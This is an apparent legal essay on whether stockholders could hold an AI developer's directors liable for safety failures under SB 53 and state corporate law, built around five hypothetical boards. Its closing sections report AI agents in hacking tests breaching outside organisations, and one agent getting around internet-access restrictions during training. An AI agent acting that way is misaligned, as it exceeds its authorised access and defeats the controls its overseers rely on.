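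Cooter's test gives the directors a surprisingly good argument about California's SB 53. New York and Illinois raise the maximum penalty for later violations, but SB 53 does not. Under the test, skipping the same safety evaluation could therefore be forbidden in Illinois but merely priced in California.

I doubt that a Delaware judge would accept this. Cooter's test comes from a scholar, and Delaware courts ask whether the company broke the law, without exempting laws that have small or flat penalties. SB 53 also makes the penalty depend on the severity of the violation, which would be odd if the penalty were a price. And $1 million would be far too low a price for the danger involved, since the act counts property damage towards catastrophic risk only when it exceeds $1 billion.

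Even a much larger fine can fail to deter a violation. The chemical company DuPont released PFOA for decades while making Teflon. By the 1980s its managers knew that PFOA was toxic and had reached local drinking water, yet they rejected what appear to have been inexpensive ways to reduce the pollution. Shapira and the economist Luigi Zingales concluded that this was probably the profitable choice. DuPont kept damaging information from regulators for years, so it could expect any penalty to be late and uncertain. An AI developer also knows far more about its models than regulators do, and it can make the same calculation.

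Some violations are too small to matter. If a clerk files a report two days late, no judge is likely to find that the directors were disloyal. Stockholders' lawyers wouldn't want the case either, because they have to investigate at their own expense before they can earn a fee. Deciding to skip biology tests on a model that might help someone make a pathogen is much more serious, even though both violations carry the same maximum penalty.

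### The directors' best answers

Directors who did not write such an incriminating memo have three better defences.

Directors can argue that the duty was unclear. Large companies constantly make decisions without knowing how a regulator will interpret a rule, and Shapira distinguishes such decisions from a planned violation of a clear requirement. If a framework promises outside testing of each "major" model, directors may honestly think that a modest update doesn't need it. That argument would be weaker if the company had tested similar updates before and stopped only when it fell behind a competitor.

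Delaware's corporation statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on expert advice, including their lawyers'. As Shapira summarises a 2023 decision about Walmart's opioid sales, directors are probably safe if counsel tells them that the company is complying, but probably not if counsel tells them that it is breaking the law and can expect only a small penalty. Advice that the framework does not require the test could therefore protect the directors in the example, while advice that the test is required but the Attorney General has never sued over one would count against them.

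Directors who use this defence may have to reveal legal advice that would normally stay confidential. Walmart gave its stockholders heavily redacted documents, and the judge held the redactions against the directors when he refused to dismiss the case. A board should therefore assume that a judge may read the advice it relies on and the facts it gave the lawyers.

Finally, directors can argue that the company disputed the law in good faith. This helped Qualcomm's directors, who knew about the competition cases in South Korea and Japan before China fined the company. Qualcomm was contesting those cases, and the Court of Chancery did not infer bad faith from the board's decision to support the company's position. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Hill uses the case as an example of illegality that may not lead to liability because the company disagrees with the finding.

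Massey also disagreed with its regulators, contesting 34% of its alleged violations in 2009, compared with 27% across the industry. Strine was unsympathetic because Massey had already pleaded guilty to crimes, and he called it a "high risk strategy" for such a company to see itself as the victim of a government conspiracy. While Qualcomm had a legal argument about how competition law applied to its business, Blankenship argued that he knew more about safety than the people enforcing the law. His argument gave no reason to think the law permitted what Massey did.

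If an AI developer honestly disputed whether SB 53 covers a particular model, its directors would look more like Qualcomm's. They would look more like Massey's if they merely thought the act was pointless because their own engineers understood the danger better than California officials. Hill also mentions companies such as Uber and Airbnb, whose strategy was to challenge the law itself, and says no court has tested how oversight liability applies to them.

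A ruling from another court that the company complied with the law would help the directors but might not end the oversight case. In a separate suit over AmerisourceBergen's opioid sales, the Court of Chancery dismissed the claims because a federal court in West Virginia had found that the company's controls complied with the law. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 2023, holding that the judge should not have treated the other court's disputed findings as established facts.

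### How much could the company recover?

Suppose the stockholders prove that the directors knowingly skipped the biology test. If the model turns out to be harmless, the company has earned an extra $300 million and paid a $1 million penalty. Judges and scholars have long suggested a net-loss rule, under which directors owe only the amount by which the company's losses from the violation exceed its gains. Here the gains exceed the losses by $299 million, so the directors would owe nothing.

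Shapira thinks the net-loss rule is bad policy because it lets disloyal directors escape liability whenever their plan works. But without it, the stockholders would keep the profits and also make the directors pay the fine. He mentions a proposal to give the recovery to the people the violation injured. In the example, the violation injured no one, and even without the net-loss rule the company could recover only the $1 million and its related costs, so few lawyers would spend years on the case.

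Stockholders might do better by trying to recover what the directors and officers gained. If a chief executive received a $10 million bonus for launching on time, the company could try to recover it as a profit from disloyalty. According to Shapira, stockholders seeking this remedy would not need to prove that the violation caused the company a loss.

If someone instead uses the model to make a pathogen and the company loses $100 billion, the loss is easily large enough, but the stockholders must connect it to the skipped test. Suppose there was a 70% chance that the test would have revealed the danger, and a 60% chance that the company would then have fixed the model in time. The chance that obeying the law would have prevented the attack is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

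If the stockholders must show that the attack probably would not have happened without the violation, a 42% chance is too low. They could still win under a looser test that requires only that the violation was a substantial factor in the loss. Shapira says the cases give little guidance on which test applies. He expects judges to resolve doubts against directors once stockholders have proved disloyalty, which could be enough for the stockholders to win at 42%. A claim based on a late filing would still fail if filing on time would have had almost no chance of preventing the attack.

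At Massey the connection was much closer, because poor ventilation and too little limestone are obvious causes of a mine explosion. The stockholders' expert estimated the company's loss from the disaster at between $900 million and $1.4 billion. Strine still thought the claims were worth far less, because their value depended on what the company could collect rather than on the damage it suffered.

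He saw several obstacles to collecting it. Stockholders would have to prove each director's state of mind, and independent directors have less reason than managers to put profit above the law. If the stockholders succeeded, the directors' insurers might refuse to pay because the wrongdoing was deliberate. Even wealthy directors might then be unable to pay an amount that mattered to a company of Massey's size. Stockholders therefore have a reason to settle before they prove that the wrongdoing was deliberate.

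Proof of a knowing violation could also hurt the company. The miners' families were suing Massey, and evidence that its leaders had deliberately broken the law could increase the damages it owed them. An AI developer sued by thousands of pandemic victims would have the same problem. Its stockholders would be trying to prove that the directors knowingly broke the law while the company's lawyers denied it in other courts.

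Massey's stockholders never got to prove their claims. When Massey merged with Alpha, they exchanged their shares for cash and Alpha shares. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, the suit was then inactive for five years, until the court dismissed it because stockholders who give up their shares in a merger lose the right to bring the company's claims. A struggling AI developer might also be sold after a disaster, and the buyer would then decide whether to sue the former directors.

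### Why the violation matters more in Nevada and Texas

The law of the state where a company is incorporated normally governs its directors' duties, wherever its offices and customers are. Under section 78.138 of Nevada's statutes, directors and officers owe damages only if they breached a duty and the breach involved "intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law". This protection applies unless the company's charter provides for greater liability, and it covers breaches of loyalty as well as care. Nevada's highest court held in 2020 that stockholders must show the director knew the conduct was wrongful.

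Texas adopted a similar standard in May 2025 with Senate Bill 29. It applies to Texas corporations listed on a national stock exchange and to others that opt in. Their stockholders must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. The law also lets these companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion.

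Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are Delaware companies, but the developer of the Grok models has ties to Nevada and Texas. Elon Musk founded xAI as a Nevada corporation in 2023. SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, acquired xAI in 2026. SpaceX stockholders who wanted to sue the company's directors over a Grok model would therefore have to do so under Texas law.

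SB 53 can apply to a developer wherever it is incorporated, so a board that knowingly skips a test required by its framework is exposed to liability in Delaware, Nevada and Texas. The states differ most when no law requires the test. In Delaware, stockholders could at least argue that the directors consciously disregarded a duty to stay informed about a deadly product. In Nevada or Texas, they would have to persuade a judge that the same neglect was intentional misconduct. That might be possible if the directors had told the testers not to send them the results, but very hard if they had never asked for them.

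## How would a claim against an AI developer's board fare?

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about any kind of AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Kahana knew of no oversight suit over self-improving AI when he wrote his Stanford Law School post. By late November 2026, no derivative suit over the safety of a frontier model had appeared in public reports, though one could have gone unnoticed. Any prediction of how such a suit would end therefore has to rely on cases about other industries.

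### The suits that stockholders have filed

Stockholders have sued boards over AI, but not over whether a model is safe. On June 30, 2026, a Microsoft stockholder brought a derivative suit against 14 directors and officers in federal court in Washington State. According to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability, the complaint alleges that they knowingly allowed copyright infringement. Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, reported a similar suit in California on November 12. The plaintiff alleges that Alphabet's directors ignored signs that the company was unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints.

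Both complaints rely on laws that already bind the companies. Copyright holders had been suing Microsoft since September 2023, so its stockholder could cite specific legal duties and the cost of defending those cases. No frontier developer is known to have suffered a ruinous loss from an unsafe model, which may be the simplest reason nobody seems to have sued a board over model safety.

Two disputes involving Elon Musk are less relevant here than they may appear. Tesla stockholders sued him and Tesla's board in Delaware in 2024 over staff and other resources he had allegedly moved to his own AI company, according to Euronews' *Tesla shareholders sue Musk for diverting resources to xAI* (2024). In his suit against OpenAI, Musk argued that the company had misused charitable donations. The judge said that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of AI" (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

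The suits that concern safety are against companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked the judge in September to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits seeking a halt to development alleged in November that five developers "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". An allegation about what a company knows doesn't establish what its directors know. But these cases could produce evidence about the directors, and a large judgment would give stockholders a loss to sue over.

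### Who could sue, and what could they see?

Until 2026 few members of the public could buy shares in a company whose main business was frontier models. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares on June 12 and Anthropic on November 19, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Rewrote Wall Street's IPO Record Books* (2026). Both companies now have many more potential plaintiffs. Under section 327 of Delaware's corporation statute, however, a stockholder bringing a derivative suit must have owned shares when the alleged wrong occurred. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares at the November listing could not bring such a suit over its tests that summer, but an employee who already held shares could.

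SpaceX's stockholders face further obstacles. The company's bylaws generally send derivative claims to the Texas Business Court (Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*). Lawyers and analysts also expect Texas law to let the company block many stockholder suits (CNA's *SpaceX would get enhanced protection from Texas laws, filing says* (2026)).

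Stockholders of a Delaware company usually begin by inspecting its records under section 220 of the state's corporation statute. Since a 2025 amendment, that section has generally limited them to formal records, such as board minutes and the materials directors received. They can seek substitutes if the company has no minutes, but they usually can't see emails until a judge has refused to dismiss their suit. This is a serious difficulty because they have to show the directors' state of mind. An email in which two directors agree not to ask about a test would be excellent evidence of bad faith, but it is the kind of document stockholders are least likely to have when they write their complaint.

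Formal records therefore matter a great deal and can help either side. In the second Boeing case they helped the directors, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance treats the records' account of safety reporting as decisive. Morrison Foerster's *Director Oversight of AI Requires Strong Processes and Good-Faith Engagement* advises boards to record that they discussed an AI problem, asked questions and directed someone to act. Minutes that say only "the board received a safety update" would show that a report arrived, but not that the directors considered it.

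### Five hypothetical boards

Suppose a Delaware company covered by SB 53 has promised in its framework to run an outside biology test before each release. In each case below, the company later loses billions of dollars because of one of its models. The last column gives the likely ruling on a motion to dismiss, so "survives" means only that the stockholders may continue their suit.

| | What the directors know | Type of risk | Closest precedent | Main defence | Likely result |
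|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Careful release | The danger and the planned safeguards | Business | *Citigroup* | The decision was informed and lawful | Dismissed |
| 2. No safety reporting | Very little, because they never asked | Compliance | *Marchand* | Occasional briefings were a system | Survives, unless the board had a minimal system |
| 3. Skipped evaluation | The company is breaking its framework | Compliance | *Massey* | Lawyers or managers said there was no problem | Survives |
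| 4. Weakened framework | The old version would have blocked the release | Business | *Citigroup* | SB 53 allows the change | Dismissed |
| 5. Testing continues | Agents have entered outside systems | Partly compliance, partly unsettled | Boeing (2021) | Nobody intended another intrusion | Probably survives |

### Hypothetical 1: The board studies the risk and releases the model

The outside testers report that the model gives amateurs some help with making a pathogen, but not enough to block its release under the framework. The directors read the full report and question the testers. They also hear from a biologist who thinks the company should wait. The directors require an extra filter on biology questions and approve the release. Eight months later, someone gets around the filter and makes a pathogen.

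AI companies routinely make decisions like this. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.

The stockholders would stress how much the directors knew, but this evidence would mostly help the directors. They had heard a biologist object, and the company may have warned in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Anthropic did according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The directors had to know about the danger to make an informed decision, and knowing that a lawful product is dangerous is different from knowing that the company is breaking the law. In *Citigroup*, Chandler refused to infer bad faith from a lawful risk that turned out terribly.

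If the company is a public benefit corporation, the directors have even more discretion. According to experts cited in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. The directors could say that they considered the public's interests and concluded that the model would do more good than harm.

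A judge would probably dismiss this suit. The stockholders' best hope would be to find a promise in the framework that the company broke, because directors have no discretion over what Larkin and colleagues call "black-and-white legal obligations". The stockholders would need the version of the framework in force on the day of the release, the testers' report as the directors received it and the minutes of the meeting. If managers had removed the worst result before sending the report, the directors would have a good defense, though the managers might not have one.

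### Hypothetical 2: The board has no regular safety reporting

This board meets eight times a year and spends its time on revenue, chips and hiring. No committee is responsible for safety. The company has published its framework, but the directors have never asked whether anyone follows it. A manager learns that the latest model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen and doesn't tell the board.

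A claim against an AI developer's board would resemble *Marchand*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed because the board had allegedly made no effort to monitor food safety. SB 53 makes the comparison closer, since the directors of a large developer almost certainly know that California regulates catastrophic risk. If the board's records show no effort at all to monitor that risk, the claim should survive a motion to dismiss.

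The outcome would be harder to predict for a board that had received one safety briefing in two years. The SolarWinds directors won with a similarly limited oversight system. But Kahana cites *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), in which auditors had warned the audit committee of Kandi Technologies, a vehicle-parts maker, about irregular transactions for years. The committee existed but failed to act, and the Court of Chancery refused to treat the mere appearance of oversight as protection. Unlike Kandi's directors, the directors here have received no warnings. A judge could find the single briefing sufficient and still think the board had done its job badly.

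The directors could also argue that SB 53 gave them a reporting system, since it requires the company to share its staff's anonymous safety reports with them every quarter. This argument is weak if no employee ever complained, because the directors would be relying on a legal requirement that someone else carried out, and in *Marchand* Strine looked for the board's own effort.

Kahana offers stockholders a broader theory. Monitoring an AI system is expensive and experts are hard to hire, so he argues that a company without adequate monitoring has usually made a rational decision to save money, which makes the failure deliberate. But this doesn't show that the directors made the decision. An engineering manager may have switched off a system's logs to make it faster, for example. Kahana himself says that the case for bad faith depends on evidence that someone specifically warned the directors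 and they went ahead anyway.

A few scheduled meetings would have avoided most of these problems. Morrison Foerster recommend regular reporting, often quarterly, with a clear way to raise urgent problems and checks that the controls work in practice. Fan and Nguyen would go further and require AI startups to have a board safety committee. Some developers already have one. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to Fortune (2026), the nonprofit that appoints all of OpenAI's directors has a committee that can veto safety decisions.

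A committee's existence makes a reporting-system claim harder to make, but stockholders would still want its agendas, attendance records and minutes. OpenAI's stockholders might have trouble getting them, since the committee belongs to the nonprofit and section 220 gives stockholders a right to the records of the company whose shares they own.

### Hypothetical 3: The founder skips a required evaluation

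The founder, who is also chief executive, wants to launch before a rival. On Monday the head of safety tells every director in writing that the company will release its model on Friday without the biology test. She quotes the company's promise in its framework to run the test and says that skipping it would violate SB 53. No director replies. The company releases the model on Friday, and the board does not discuss the matter at its next two meetings.

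Stockholders would have a stronger claim here than in any of the other four cases, because the directors know what the law requires and that the company is about to break it. In *Massey*, Strine wrote that directors can't be loyal while knowingly letting their company profit by breaking the law. In February 2026, the Court of Chancery also applied the red-flag theory to sexual misconduct at work, holding that a board and senior officers could face claims for failing to respond in good faith to clear warnings of it (Akin, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, 2026). A warning of illegal conduct can evidently matter even if it has nothing to do with the safety of the company's product.

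The directors' best defence would be a document showing that they responded. If the company's lawyer had advised on Tuesday that the framework didn't cover this model, they could say they relied on her advice in good faith. They could also point to a promise from the founder to run the test within a week, as Boeing's directors pointed to management's work on incorrect stamping. The promise would be less convincing if nobody checked whether he kept it, and in this example the test would come too late to make the release lawful.

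The directors might also say that the founder controlled the company and would have ignored or replaced them. This is a weak defence, because directors without the votes to remove a chief executive can still object, record their objection and consult lawyers. It would also fit some companies better than others. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but an independent trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, so the founders couldn't vote those directors out for insisting on a test.

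The founder would face a greater risk of liability than the board. He decided to skip the evaluation, and as an officer he has less protection from the company's charter. Section 102(b)(7) lets a charter exempt officers from damages for some kinds of carelessness, but not in a derivative suit. The stockholders could therefore recover from him for gross negligence even if they failed to prove bad faith.

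Much of the case would depend on what the head of safety told the board. A message to the whole board that quotes the clause is far better evidence than an informal remark to one director. The stockholders would also want the framework, any legal advice and the agendas of the next two meetings. If those agendas include the founder's bonus for launching on time but not the test, the directors will find it hard to argue that they needed more time to respond. To recover the company's loss, the stockholders would still have to show that it resulted from skipping the test.

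### Hypothetical 4: The company weakens its framework before a release

The framework forbids releasing any model that helps more than 2 of 40 untrained volunteers pass the pathogen test. The new model helps 11. A week before launch, the directors raise the limit to 15. The company publishes the revised framework on Monday, explaining that rival models already provide similar help, and releases the model on Wednesday.

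This is probably lawful under SB 53, though many people would think it looks terrible. The act lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, and this company published both before the release. The directors have accepted more danger, so the case again resembles *Citigroup*. Wanting to keep up with a rival is an ordinary reason for a lawful business decision, though it would not excuse breaking the law.

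Developers do loosen their safety policies. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, reports that version 2.0 of the company's safety policy replaced some numerical limits with descriptions in October 2024. SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, then cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, version 3.0 entirely removed the commitment to pause on February 24, 2026. Regret over such changes, even if reasonable, does not give stockholders a basis for an oversight claim.

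Stockholders would do better to challenge the explanation for the limit. Suppose an early draft of the board's memo said that a limit of 15 would "clear this model and the next two", and nobody at the company had looked at what rival models could do. The law doesn't forbid choosing a limit because the model meets it, but publishing an invented reason could violate SB 53, which bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the directors knew the reason was invented, they approved a violation of the act.

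The dates of the vote, the publication and the release would show whether the company followed the procedure, and drafts of the explanation would show whether the explanation was honest. If the company followed the procedure and the explanation was honest, a judge would probably dismiss the suit. In Europe, the company must still mitigate systemic risks after the amendment, whatever limit it has set for itself.

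### Hypothetical 5: Testing continues after agents enter outside systems

In March, managers tell the directors that agents in a hacking test have entered the systems of two outside companies. The managers don't yet know how to prevent this from happening again. The directors note the report and turn to the next item. The tests continue with the same settings, and in April the agents get into a hospital's network and shut down much of its equipment.

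The first Boeing case is the closest comparison. After the Lion Air crash, the directors put off an investigation, and an aircraft of the same type then crashed for the same reason. Here too, the directors receive a specific warning, and the harm that follows closely matches it. The claim would therefore avoid a weakness that defeated the stockholders in the second Boeing case, where reports of general factory problems did not match the missing bolts.

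The law is less helpful to these stockholders than it was to Boeing's. Detailed regulations governed Boeing's aircraft, while it is unclear whether an unintended intrusion is a crime. The directors could argue that they faced an unfamiliar business risk, as the SolarWinds directors did. That argument would fail if the company had promised in its framework to suspend a test after losing control of an agent, because continuing the test would then violate SB 53. Without such a promise, much would depend on whether a judge thought that directors who knew about two intrusions could honestly believe a third was acceptable.

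The directors would also say that the tests were meant to find dangers before the public did. This is a good reason to keep testing, but it doesn't explain why they left the settings unchanged, and they would need some evidence that they had asked about alternatives. Even a short delay while engineers isolated the agents better would have given them a much stronger defence.

I think the claim would probably survive, though I'm less confident than I am about the skipped evaluation. Stockholders would need the first incident report, the date the directors received it, and the minutes of what they did next. Technical records could show that the settings never changed, but stockholders may not get those records through a section 220 inspection. A regulator's investigation might make them public first.

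### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and it then moved to contain them. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

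Despite these changes, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access on September 20, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By September 25 OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites over the summer. Another incident that year involved a Medicare portal. Hindustan Times reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company would not resume training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards.

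Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30, and that they occurred during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident in September.

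In the hypothetical, the board hears about an intrusion and testing continues unchanged. Both real companies changed what they were doing, at least after the dates they have made public. OpenAI's later incidents show that its first measures weren't enough, but directors don't act in bad faith merely because a response fails. Both boards would compare their responses with that of Boeing's board, whose safety committee met within a day of the door-plug accident.

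The public record leaves out most of what a judge would need to know about the directors. It shows that OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20, but not when its board heard about it or what the directors had heard about earlier tests. If OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, as California alleges, the directors may have received regular summaries and watched managers tighten the controls each time, or they may have received nothing. Stockholders would try to bring a red-flag claim in the first case and a reporting-system claim in the second, but neither case proves bad faith.

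For Anthropic, the important period runs from the first intrusion in April to the disclosure on July 30. If the company discovered the intrusions only in July, its directors could not have knowingly let them continue in May. If it knew earlier, stockholders would want to know who told the board and which tests went ahead afterwards. Anthropic warned investors in October that its models might gain access to other organisations' systems, so its directors would find it harder to call a future intrusion unforeseeable. Still, a general warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that a director knew about any particular intrusion.

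Stockholders would also have to show that the neglect caused their own company a loss. Hugging Face's losses become OpenAI's only if Hugging Face recovers them from OpenAI. The pauses may have been expensive, but a court is unlikely to make directors pay for precautions. The stronger claim would be for penalties, settlements or lost business that the company could have avoided if its directors had acted on an earlier warning.
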